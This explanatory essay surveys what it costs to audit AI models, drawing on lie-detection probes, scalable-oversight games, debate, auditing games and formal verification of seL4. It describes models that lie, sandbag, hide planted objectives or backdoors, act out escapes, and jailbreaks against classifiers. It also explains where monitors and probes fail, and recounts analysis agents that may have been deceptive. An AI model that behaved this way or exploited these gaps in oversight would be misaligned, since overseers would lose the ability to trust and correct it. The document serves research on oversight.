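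The second task was to catch a company that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues picked substitutes that reversed the answer but left the model about equally confident. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

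Probes given only the yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, regardless of their size or number of queries. Averaged over all probe sizes and amounts of data, access to the numerical score behind each answer added 0.08. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the one nearest the input added another 0.05. Using more than about 100 queries per model helped little, and probe size hardly mattered except for the very smallest probes.

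To detect a swap from the answer alone, a probe would have to learn what the target model computes. An auditor with the weights can run the model on the original query and compare the two answers. This check has a run ratio of one and would beat every probe in the experiment, provided the company supplies the weights it actually uses.

### Detecting lies in large language models

In the third task, the probe had to decide whether a language model's reply was a lie. The four target models had 24 to 72 billion parameters, and the transcripts came from a public dataset, Liars' Bench. A user asked whether a simple statement was true, such as that Bishkek is the name of a city, and separate instructions told the model either to be truthful or to deceive. In one lie, Llama described Bishkek as a type of Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

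Each level of access adds a block of 1,200 to 30,000 parameters to the probe. With all eight levels, the largest probe has about 240,000 parameters, 100,000 times fewer than the smallest target model has.

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves, each joining the combinations of resources that give the same audit quality. If a curve runs from many queries and little access to few queries and more access, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other. If it runs parallel to a resource's axis, more of that resource doesn't improve the audit.

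The table shows the average AUROC of probes with 30,000 parameters per block. "Outputs only" means the text of the reply and the probabilities the model gave its tokens.

| Target model | 100 transcripts, outputs only | 3,000 transcripts, outputs only | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 24 billion | 0.691 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
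| Gemma, 27 billion | 0.788 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 0.728 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 0.701 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |

For Mistral and Gemma, an auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers does at least as well as an auditor with 100 transcripts and access to one hidden layer, so about 30 times the data can make up for the missing access. For Llama and Qwen, 30 times the data isn't enough. The first hidden layer provides most of the benefit of access, since each further layer adds 0.01 or less on average.

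A larger probe can't replace either resource. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 at any level of access. A logistic regression, which only takes a weighted sum of its inputs, did about as well as the best probe almost everywhere. Once the largest probes had access to a few hidden layers, they fitted their training transcripts almost perfectly, so a lack of capacity doesn't explain their remaining errors.

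The probes can be this small because the target model has already done most of the computation. Replaying about 5,400 transcripts through Llama took 1.2 GPU-hours, while fitting one block of a probe took about 23 seconds on one GPU, including the search for good settings.

The auditor still needs labelled examples. Liars' Bench includes a statement for a given model only if the model answered it correctly under at least four neutral prompts, because otherwise a wrong answer might show ignorance rather than deception. Each label therefore requires extra runs of the target model and somebody who knows the right answer.

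### Overseers and models as rated players

Probes learn one narrow task. A language model can oversee another on many tasks without special training, and Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how its success depends on the difference in ability. They treated oversight as a game and rated the players with the Elo system used in chess. Each model received one rating as an overseer, G, and another as an opponent trying to defeat oversight, H. They fitted these ratings to the results of games between all pairs of models, using the formula:

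P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent in the game wins one time in 11. Engels and colleagues then fitted lines relating these ratings to each model's general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. They used these lines to estimate how often an overseer would succeed against a model 400 points above it in general ability.

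| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Identify, with four other villagers, the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two debaters have argued for opposite ones | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a backdoor hidden in a short Python program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a story about a fictional company | 9.4% |

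Debate appears to be by far the safest game, but an accuracy of 51.7% is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by picking at random.

The estimates also assume that the overseer can work through a chain of intermediate models, much like the one Christiano proposed, using the number of steps that works best for each game. Suppose an overseer beats opponents of its own general ability ten times out of 11, and ratings in the game rise one for one with general ability. Against a model 800 points above it, the overseer wins 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, in which each model that passes oversight becomes the next overseer, each step succeeds 76% of the time. All four succeed 33% of the time, up from 9%, but oversight still usually fails. Dividing the gap into five steps lowers the overall success rate slightly, because the added chance to fail outweighs the benefit of smaller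 steps.

In Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped overseers but made little difference to opponents. In Backdoor Code, it helped opponents more than overseers, but only because stronger opponents were more likely to write a backdoor that worked. They were no better at hiding a working one. Even the strongest opponents did not succeed much more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers, so the 10% estimate extrapolates well beyond the games that the models played.

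Engels and colleagues told the models to be deceptive, and they acknowledge that acting out an escape in a story is very different from escaping. Elo ratings have no fixed relation to FLOP, so a 400-point gap can't be converted into a run ratio.

### Weak judges of strong debaters

In theory, debate lets a judge settle questions it couldn't answer alone, but experiments have given mixed results. In some early experiments, debate improved the judge's accuracy on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too. Some of the gain therefore seems to come from the evidence the debaters pass on rather than from better checking.

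In their own experiment, a strong model solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle, and the same model, acting as a critic, said whether it agreed with the solution. A weaker model, which could see everything, then judged whether the solution was right. In the comparison condition, there was no critic, and the first model defended its own solution. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to its performance on right and wrong solutions.

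The critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models and made no significant difference for the other two. Under a simpler prompt, one of the three pairs gained only 7 points. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions.

The difference in problem-solving ability between a model and its judge did not predict how much the critic would help. Qwen3.5-122B solved 74% of the programming problems and its judge solved 65%, and the critic helped a lot. gpt-oss-120B solved 68% and its judge solved 59%, but the critic hardly helped.

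Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated the critic's statements as claims to check. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge checked solutions far less often after seeing the critic's statements. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

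The judge here is weaker than the target model, but the critic is the same size as the target. The critic can use about as much compute to read and reason about a solution as the target used to produce it, so the run ratio of the whole audit may be one or more. The ratio won't necessarily rise as models grow. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work which found that larger models write answers that are harder to criticise but are also better critics.

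People may benefit more from debate than weak language models do. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran experiments in which 507 people judged claims about little-known scientific and technological developments. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges' accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after they read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. When a single adviser argued for one side, accuracy did not change significantly (51% before, 49% after). Even with debate, accuracy was not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

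When language models judged the same kind of debate, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. In most settings, debate did not help the weaker models nearly as much as it helped people.

Debate may also be the wrong format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two advisers work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. The weakest judges did 6.3% better with the consensus than with a debate, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. These figures come from one pair of advisers. A consensus also gives the judge no warning if both advisers make the same mistake or hide the same thing.

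### Giving the judge more compute

The debate experiments also tested spending more compute on the judging, including by letting the debate run for longer. Elasky and colleagues removed the rounds in which the proposer and critic answer each other and found no measurable change in the judge's score. A single independent critique provided most of the benefit for less compute.

Another approach is to add more judges. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three to seven language models that either discussed the debate or voted on it separately. Neither method significantly improved the group's accuracy, even in larger panels. With human judges, a weighted vote raised accuracy from 46% to 65%.

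Discussion sometimes moved panels of identical models towards the wrong answer. Outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were right than when they were wrong, even when the judges that were right had been more confident. On panels of different models, outnumbered judges changed their answers more often when they were wrong. Ten copies of the same judge take ten times the compute of one, but their votes aren't independent if they share the same mistakes.

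Failures with longer debates and larger panels don't show that letting a single judge reason for longer, which uses compute differently, would also fail. A judge that reasons for longer can check the kind of steps that the judges in the two unsuccessful pairs took on trust.

### Auditing games

All these auditors knew what they were looking for, such as a lie, a wrong answer or a backdoor. In an auditing game, by contrast, one team plants a fault in a model, and other teams try to discover what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with access to the model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

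This suggests that access matters a lot, but the teams of people may also have differed in skill. The comparison also doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the training data, which may contain direct evidence of what the model was trained to do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) extends the idea to sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could.

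A game between human teams is hard to repeat often enough to compare methods. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, therefore built 56 models to audit and an automated investigator, which is a language model that chooses among auditing tools. Each of the 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation, and does not disclose it when asked directly.

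The most effective tools used other language models to write varied prompts for the target. Such tools need only the target's answers, so they use compute instead of relying on more access to the model, as the successful team in the 2025 game did. Each prompt requires one run of the model that writes it and one run of the target.

The way Sheshadri and colleagues planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily the investigator found it. Models that learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations. Better training against confessing made the audit harder still. An audit, like formal verification, can therefore become harder even when the model is no larger.

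### Faults that nobody planted

Goyal and colleagues also tested their lie probes, without retraining, on three kinds of lie that the probes had not seen in training:

- After a user states a harmful purpose, the model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question.
- The model picks the wrong option in a multiple-choice question about weapons or hacking.
- The model describes its own character falsely, for example by calling itself selfish.

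With the most data and full access, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar lies to 0.67 on new ones. The probes did no better than guessing on wrong multiple-choice answers from Llama and Mistral.

When the probes could see hidden layers, increasing their training data from 100 transcripts to 3,000 improved their detection of familiar lies but lowered their average AUROC on new ones by 0.015 to 0.028. Making the probes 25 times larger raised that average by 0.03. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes may partly have learned to recognise the instruction to deceive. If so, they could miss the lies of a model that lies without being told to.

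An AUROC measured on a balanced dataset can also make a probe look more useful than it would be in practice. About half the replies in the training data are lies. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies but also flags 5% of honest replies. If only one reply in 10,000 is a lie, the probe raises about 500 false alarms for every lie it catches.

Auditing games have a similar limitation. If an investigator found the hidden behaviour in all 56 AuditBench models, the rule of three would put the upper bound on its miss rate at about 5%. But the models have only 14 different hidden behaviours between them. If success depends mainly on the behaviour, the effective sample size is closer to 14, and the upper bound rises to about 19%. Even then, the bound applies only to behaviours like those in the benchmark, which researchers could think of and train into a model. It does not cover an attacker who knows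 the auditor's methods, as in the backdoor game of Christiano and colleagues.

Labels will also become harder to obtain as models become more capable. To label a reply as a lie, somebody has to establish what the model would otherwise have answered and whether that answer is true. Liars' Bench can do this for lies that models are instructed to tell because people can look up the facts, such as whether Bishkek is a city. If a model can answer a question that nobody else can, an auditor has no labelled lies about it to train or test a probe.

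## What verifying ordinary software has cost

A proof that a program follows its specification covers every possible input, and writing one doesn't require labelled examples of failure. Teams have written such proofs for some ordinary software, and a few recorded how much work it took. In the best-documented case, the proof took five times as much labour as the program, or nine times if we count the tools the team built while working on it.

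### The seL4 microkernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware and decides which program may use which part of the memory. A microkernel contains only the functions that can't run outside the kernel. seL4 is a microkernel with about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers finished proving that the code never does anything its specification rules out. Among other things, this means that no program running on seL4 can crash the kernel, even if the program is badly written or malicious. The proof assumes that the hardware and a few pieces of unverified code work correctly.

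According to *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein and colleagues, 2014), writing the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years and the proof took 20.5. About 9 of those went into general tools and libraries that other projects can reuse, and 11 went into the proof of seL4 itself. The team expected a similar proof for a new kernel to take 6 person-years. Using a program that estimates effort from the number of lines of code, the team estimated that ordinary development of a kernel this size would take 4 person-years.

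| Comparison | Person-years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All proof work, against writing the kernel | 20.5 and 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Proof of seL4 alone, against writing the kernel | 11 and 2.2 | 5 |
| Predicted proof of a second kernel, against writing seL4 | 6 and 2.2 | 2.7 |
| Kernel and all proof work, against ordinary development | 22.7 and 4 | 5.7 |
| Predicted second kernel with its proof, against ordinary development | 8 and 4 | 2 |

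Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that verified software has taken about five times the effort of good ordinary engineering. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a round total of 25 person-years for that project and thinks repeating it would take fewer than 10.

The kernel and its proof cost $362 per line, and the team estimated that a second kernel would cost $127 per line. By an industry rule of thumb, certifying software at level 6 of the Common Criteria, a security scheme with seven levels, costs $1,000 per line, or about three times as much as the kernel and its proof. The team's first paper gave the certification figure as $10,000, which would make the difference nearly 30 times, but the 2014 paper corrects this as an "embarrassing typo". The proof also established more than certification does, because even level 7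 doesn't require a formal link between the design and the code.

In microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), Gernot Heiser, one of seL4's developers, estimates that seL4 cost only two to three times as much as Pistachio, an unverified microkernel that another university team had built a few years earlier. All these figures come from people with a stake in verification, and those for a second kernel are predictions.

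Student projects and work on a version for another processor had found 16 defects in the kernel's C code before its verification began in earnest. Verification found another 144, many of them simple typing errors. The kernel had not gone through the testing that a commercial product would get, so the comparison probably overstates the benefit of the proof.

### Finding a proof and checking it

The seL4 team wrote its proof for Isabelle, a proof assistant, which is a program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier steps by fixed logical rules. Checking a proof takes little work because Isabelle doesn't have to search for the next step. If a proof has 20 steps and there are 10 plausible moves at each, a blind search may have to try 10^20 sequences, while a checker only has to check 20 steps. The team's machines recheck the proofs after every change to the code and report which parts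 no longer hold.

People did most of the searching, mainly for invariants. An invariant is a statement that is true before and after every operation of the kernel, such as "every reference in use points to an object of the right type". When the kernel deletes an object, nothing else may still refer to it. Searching the whole memory for references would be slow, so the code makes one quick local check. To prove that this check is enough, the team had to find a chain of invariants relating objects and references, then show that no other kernel operation breaks them.

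The proof had two stages. Showing that the detailed design matches the abstract specification took 8 person-years, 80% of which went into invariants. Showing that the C code matches the design took less than 3 person-years. So most of the labour went into working out why the design is correct.

### How proof effort grows with size

If the ratio of proof effort to programming effort stayed at five for programs of any size, verification would be expensive but predictable. Measurements on the seL4 proofs suggest that the ratio rises. Klein and colleagues bring together three of them:

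- Across the kernel's functions, the length of the specification grows in proportion to the length of the code.
- The effort of writing a proof grows in proportion to its length. Staples, Jeffery and colleagues (2014) found this by comparing person-weeks with lines of proof in nine pieces of work related to seL4.
- The length of a proof grows with the square of the size of the statement it proves. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*, found this across 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof. They measured a statement's size by the number of distinct definitions it depends on.

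Together these imply that a program twice as long takes four times as much proof effort. A kernel ten times the size of seL4 would then need 1,100 person-years of proof, compared with 11 for seL4. If ordinary development grew in proportion to the code, from 4 person-years to 40, the ratio of proof effort to development effort would rise from about 3 to about 28.

Klein and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in this chain of reasoning. The three studies did not measure quite the same things, and the square law is much weaker unless the researchers first discount definitions that a statement mentions but its proof never uses. A later study of about 200 collections of proofs found a good fit in only about 50, though software proofs were the most common kind among those 50. No formula can predict the effort for every program, because a short statement, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, can have an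 extremely long proof.

Comparisons between projects support the same conclusion, but there are too few to establish it. microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives sizes for six verified systems, two of them unnamed. The final column shows the proof's length divided by the square of the specification's length, with both lengths in thousands of lines. "Interactive" means that people wrote the proof step by step, and "automated" means that a solver filled in most of the steps.

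| System | Proving | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | interactive | 8,500 | 4,900 | 165,000 | 19 | 7 |
| CertiKOS | interactive | 6,500 | 1,400 | 95,000 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | interactive | 3,800 | 1,700 | 24,000 | 6 | 8 |
| Ironclad | automated | 7,000 | 3,500 | 33,000 | 5 | 3 |
| Unnamed, larger | automated | 4,600 | 2,300 | 11,000 | 2 | 2 |
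| Unnamed, smaller | automated | 500 | 600 | 5,000 | 10 | 14 |

seL4 looks the least efficient of the six by lines of proof per line of code, but it does slightly better than SeKVM and far better than CertiKOS once we allow for how much its specification requires. For this reason, Heiser thinks the ratio is meaningless. He also objects to the usual summary of seL4 as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, because the 20 person-years include work on reusable libraries and the 200,000 lines include some that a program generated.

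Engineers usually deal with this growth by dividing a system into parts. If a specification splits into ten independent parts of equal size, each part needs a hundredth of the whole system's proof effort, and all ten together need a tenth. Heiser warns that real parts are never fully independent, and that somebody also has to prove that they work together. He doubts that dividing seL4 would help at all, because nearly everything in it is connected to everything else.

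The same connections make some changes hard to verify. A small local optimisation took a day to write and two or three days to verify. A call that combines several existing ones took a day to write and about a week to verify. But one change that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to verify, or 17% of the original proof effort, because it broke invariants that many other parts of the proof relied on.

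### Compilers and aircraft

CompCert, which Klein and colleagues mention as a commercial product, is a compiler that has been proved to preserve the meaning of any valid C program it translates into machine code. The seL4 team used an ordinary compiler and proved only that the machine code for seL4 matched its C code. That proof took about two person-years. Verifying the compiler is more useful to a company that compiles thousands of programs, but a team with one program can manage with verifying that program's machine code. Someone auditing learned models has a similar choice between proving that a training method always produces acceptable models and checking each model after training.

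Civil aviation has an excellent safety record and still relies mainly on tests. Goodloe describes the process in *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*. Engineers list the hazards, turn the requirements into a precise specification, and trace every later design choice back to it. The guideline DO-178C sets how thoroughly tests must exercise the code. For the most critical software, tests must produce every possible outcome of each decision and of each condition within it, and must show that each condition can change the decision by itself. A decision with ten yes-or-no conditions has 1,024 possible combinations, but 11 well-chosen tests can meet this standard.

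A small number of tests can be informative because the code shows where its behaviour can change. Programmers also help by following strict rules, such as never letting a function call itself. Even then, a test suite can follow every path through a program and miss a fault. Klein and colleagues give the example of a kernel that writes wrong data into the tables that control access to memory, which testing every path would not necessarily reveal.

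For neural networks, a common substitute is to choose tests that activate every neuron. Goodloe considers this easy to achieve and not very meaningful. The number of active neurons is weak evidence of whether a network will behave the same way on inputs that resemble the tested ones.

### Proofs written by language models

If proofs are expensive because of the labour they take, a machine that writes them could make them much cheaper. *AI could make formal verification economically viable at scale* (2025) argues that language models can already write proofs with guidance from an expert, and predicts full automation within years. Proofs suit these models unusually well because a proof assistant rejects every invalid step. Although the models often make confident mistakes, nobody has to review the proof by hand.

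On this argument, verification becomes worthwhile once a proof costs less than the expected cost of the bugs it would prevent. If a program has a 5% chance of containing a bug that would cost its owner a million dollars, a proof is worth up to $50,000. Cheaper proofs would therefore make verification worthwhile for more programs. AI may also increase the expected cost of bugs, by writing large amounts of code that nobody reads closely and by helping attackers find the holes in it.

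The proof of seL4 took 11 person-years, and an 80% cut, which is not enormous, would bring that down to the 2.2 it took to write the kernel. A proof written by a model might also take little compute. If a line of proof takes 20 tokens and a 70-billion-parameter model makes a thousand attempts at each of seL4's 165,000 lines of proof, it writes 3.3 billion tokens. That takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 0.01% of the compute for training the model. Reading the code and the earlier proofs would add to this. It is doubtful, though, that a thousand attempts at each line would be enough, because the hard part of the work was finding invariants, and a missing invariant can make every attempt at a line fail.

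In April 2025 Heiser saw no realistic prospect of automated provers handling anything as complex as seL4 soon. He was writing about solvers that search for a proof by fixed methods, not language models, so his forecast doesn't directly contradict the optimistic one. Even if language models do much better, proof effort may still grow with the square of the specification's size. Automated proofs would then require compute instead of scarce experts, and the compute required would grow faster than the software.

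A proof assistant also can't check whether a specification describes what we want. Heiser illustrates this with a program that sorts a list of numbers. We might require the output to be a list of the same length, in increasing order. A program that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on meets this requirement, and this is easy to prove. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules that program out, but still allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. A machine rewarded for producing code with a valid proof is likely to find such gaps, so people would have to spend more of their time on specifications as proofs became easier to produce.

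### Where the comparison with learned models fails

The ratios above compare one kind of human labour with another, so none of them can be used as the ratio of verification effort to training effort for a language model. Making a language model takes mostly compute, and a proof about it might take human labour, compute or both.

The specification is a larger difference. seL4's ran to 4,900 lines, and people could write it because they had decided what the kernel should do. Goodloe points out that the developers of a program that recognises birds have gigabytes of examples but no definition of a hummingbird. Galois, a company that verifies software, explains in *Formal methods + AI* that people turn to machine learning exactly where they can't define the right behaviour themselves. Goodloe advises using learned components in critical systems where a specification does exist. Collision warnings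 for aircraft are one example, and verifiers have settled many claims about networks that issue them.

A short claim about a language model, such as that it never outputs a particular password, may still need a long proof. After proving that seL4's C code matched its specification, the seL4 team proved that no program can change data without permission. The second proof took only 7.4 person-months because the team could reason about the specification and ignore the code. The team estimated that a direct proof about the code would have taken about ten times as long. Nobody has a simpler description of a large language model that provably matches its weights, so a proof would have to reason about the weights directly.

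Programmers can also change code that is hard to verify. The seL4 team made 54 changes to the C code only to make the proof easier, and chose a design in which invariants were easier to find. One drawback was a slower response to signals from the hardware. In 2014 the longest possible delay was about ten times what the team thought achievable. Shortening it would have required letting long operations pause at more points, and most of the extra invariants this introduced would have been hard to prove. Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but doing so made the image classifiers described earlier considerably less accurate. They can't rearrange a few of a network's weights by hand and know that it will still do the same job.

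A proof is paid for once and covers every later run. The roughly $3.1 million for seL4, spread over a million devices, comes to about $3 each. A proof about a frozen model would have the same advantage. But retraining can change every weight at once, and Galois notes that even repeating the same training usually produces a different model. If changing 5% of a kernel can take 17% of the original proof effort, a proof about one version of a model may be of little use for the next.

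### Verifying the model or the software around it

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular library for testing software, likes formal verification but thinks its advocates promise too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he argues that models with even a few billion parameters are far too large for verification tools, and the results of the verification contest support him. He also argues that a proof becomes irrelevant if it treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact. He is right about claims that hold only narrowly, but when a claim holds by a wide margin, a proof can allow for the largest possible rounding error.

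Hatfield-Dodds also criticizes the plan in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which has three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in it, and a verifier that proves that the AI system meets the specification. He replies that this only moves the problem, because somebody must then show that the model of the world is accurate. His example is a machine that makes DNA to order, but only after a proof that the DNA is harmless to people. Biologists don't know what much of human DNA does, and he thinks such a proof would need a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

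Defenders of guaranteed-safe AI answer that they have narrower properties in mind. Proving that a machine can't make certain viruses requires a list of those viruses and a description of the machine, but not a simulation of the human body. They also point out that nobody has to verify arbitrary software, because engineers can design a system and its proof together, as the seL4 team did. Many of them care less about proving properties of an AI system than about using AI to build servers, locks and networks that no AI system can break into.

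This last aim is the most realistic, because the specification only has to cover the thing being protected. To prove that a server resists every attack, an engineer has to describe only that server, but proving that an AI agent will never attack any server would require describing every server, including bugs that nobody has discovered. Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software too, but denies that it can replace work on AI safety. Ordinary software won't match learned models at the tasks they do best, so people will keep using the models.

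A small verified program can also limit what an unverified one does. Goodloe describes monitors that check a system while it runs, for example to keep an aircraft with a learned autopilot inside a permitted area. Comparing a position with a boundary takes only a few operations, however large the autopilot's network is. seL4 can also isolate programs from one another. In a US military research programme, a helicopter's mission computer ran on seL4. Professional attackers were given full control of one part of its software and could not get into the rest. The same attackers had broken into earlier versions of the programme's vehicles.

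An auditor could use either method without understanding the model. But both work only for harm that crosses a boundary somebody can specify, such as the edge of a flight area or access to a file. Neither works when a nurse asks a chatbot for a dose and it gives a lethal one, because the answer goes where the system's designers meant it to go.

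## What audits cost in practice, and rules for how that should grow

A chatbot's answer could help someone kill people without crossing any boundary that a verified monitor could enforce, so a company that wants to stop such answers has to judge the answers themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it has published how much compute this takes.

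### Judging every answer

Anthropic's judges are classifiers, language models trained only to label text as harmful or harmless. According to *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) from 86% to 4.4% and increased compute by 23.7%. The later version adds roughly 1% when used with Claude Opus 4.0, so the run ratio fell from about 0.24 to about 0.01.

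These percentages depend on the model being guarded. If a smaller model took a fifth as much compute per token as Opus, the same classifiers would add about 5%. The first figure is also an estimate. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the first version, derives the overhead from the number of tokens each classifier would read and write, using 1,000 exchanges that Anthropic's researchers sampled from real traffic.

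Most of the saving came from not reading harmless exchanges closely. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first tried a small classifier that read everything and passed about 10% of it to a classifier that used three times as much compute. The small one took 77% of the total compute because it read ten times as much. They then replaced it with a probe that uses activations Claude computes anyway. By their count, a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 FLOP per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion. The probe passes on about 5.5% of exchanges. If the second classifier takes a fifth as much compute as the run it checks, it adds 1.1% to the compute of running the model.

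It is less clear that the newer system, which uses less compute, is also safer. Paid attackers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts (0.005 per thousand), compared with 13 in 695,000 attempts against the previous system (0.019 per thousand). But the newer system's result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.024 per thousand, so this test alone can't show an improvement.

The task also suits a small checker because people can describe which information about weapons a model must not give, and Claude isn't trying to hide that information from the probe. Agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools, can do harm in many more ways. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors all tool use by customers of Astra, its most advanced released model, for signs that the model is pursuing something its users don't want. OpenAI says this takes significant compute, though *Exstill*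 gives no figure.

### The price of testing a new model

Testing the newest models before release is getting more expensive, even though testing models at a fixed level of ability is getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) combined the number of tokens that models used on standard tests with the prices companies charged between April 2024 and November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, while the price of running the best model available rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models became larger and reasoned at greater length before answering.

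The estimated price rise rests on only five to seven record-setting models for each test. Prices also include the seller's profit, so they are only a rough guide to compute. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that hardware of a given performance gets 30% cheaper each year. At that rate, if profit margins stayed the same, the compute for a test would have grown by a factor of about 4 to 26 a year, which is faster than its price grew. The test's training ratio rises whenever training compute grows more slowly than that.

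Tests of agents are especially expensive. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) describes a project that spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs, using nine models and nine tests. Running one of these agent tests, GAIA, once on a leading model can cost $2,829. Another project found that the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold depending on how it set up the agents.

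The $40,000 is $1.84 per run. At that price, the 30 million failure-free runs needed to support a claim of less than one failure in ten million would cost $55 million. In the Llama example, the same number of short chats took less than 0.1% of the training compute.

*Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates that thorough evaluation of new capabilities costs perhaps millions of dollars a year. It also gives a reason for paying early, which is that a new capability soon becomes much cheaper to run, and many more people can then use it. An auditor who waits for the price to fall will learn about a dangerous capability at about the time it becomes widely available.

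### When outside evaluators run out of time

More money would not solve every problem outside evaluators have. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they now get days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Several testers often have to share one connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can query it. Once they reach the cap, a bigger budget doesn't let them use more compute.

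The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach had a lot of compute for a team of three. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that they used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days, ten times what the project with nine models spent. OpenAI also raised their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

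There were about 1,300 transcripts to read, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged five million tokens, AI agents could read them all in about 16 minutes at the final limit, while one person working full-time would need about 160 years.

The researchers therefore left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models, which became one of the investigation's main weaknesses. One agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. The agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the attacker they were reading about. About 5% of the attackers were themselves copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had been deceptive. More compute would have produced more analysis, but the researchers already had over a thousand pages of it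 and could check only some.

Time and access mattered at least as much. OpenAI and the researchers had planned a two-day visit with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a much fuller set, the researchers substantially revised and extended their findings. OpenAI had locked away the main model after the incident, and the agreed questions did not cover how training had produced its behaviour. METR acknowledges that a full investigation that covers the causes in training could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

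Auditors also have to repeat some of their work. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

### A promised share of compute

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on controlling AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received the promised share.

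Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, it would have covered research as well as audits, and it applied only to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. If the company went on to use ten times that amount over the four years, the team's share would have been 2%. A company making such a pledge needs to state which total the share is taken from, and outsiders need a way to check it. Brundage and colleagues include compute allocation among the non-public records that auditors should be able to see.

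### How an audit's share changes as models grow

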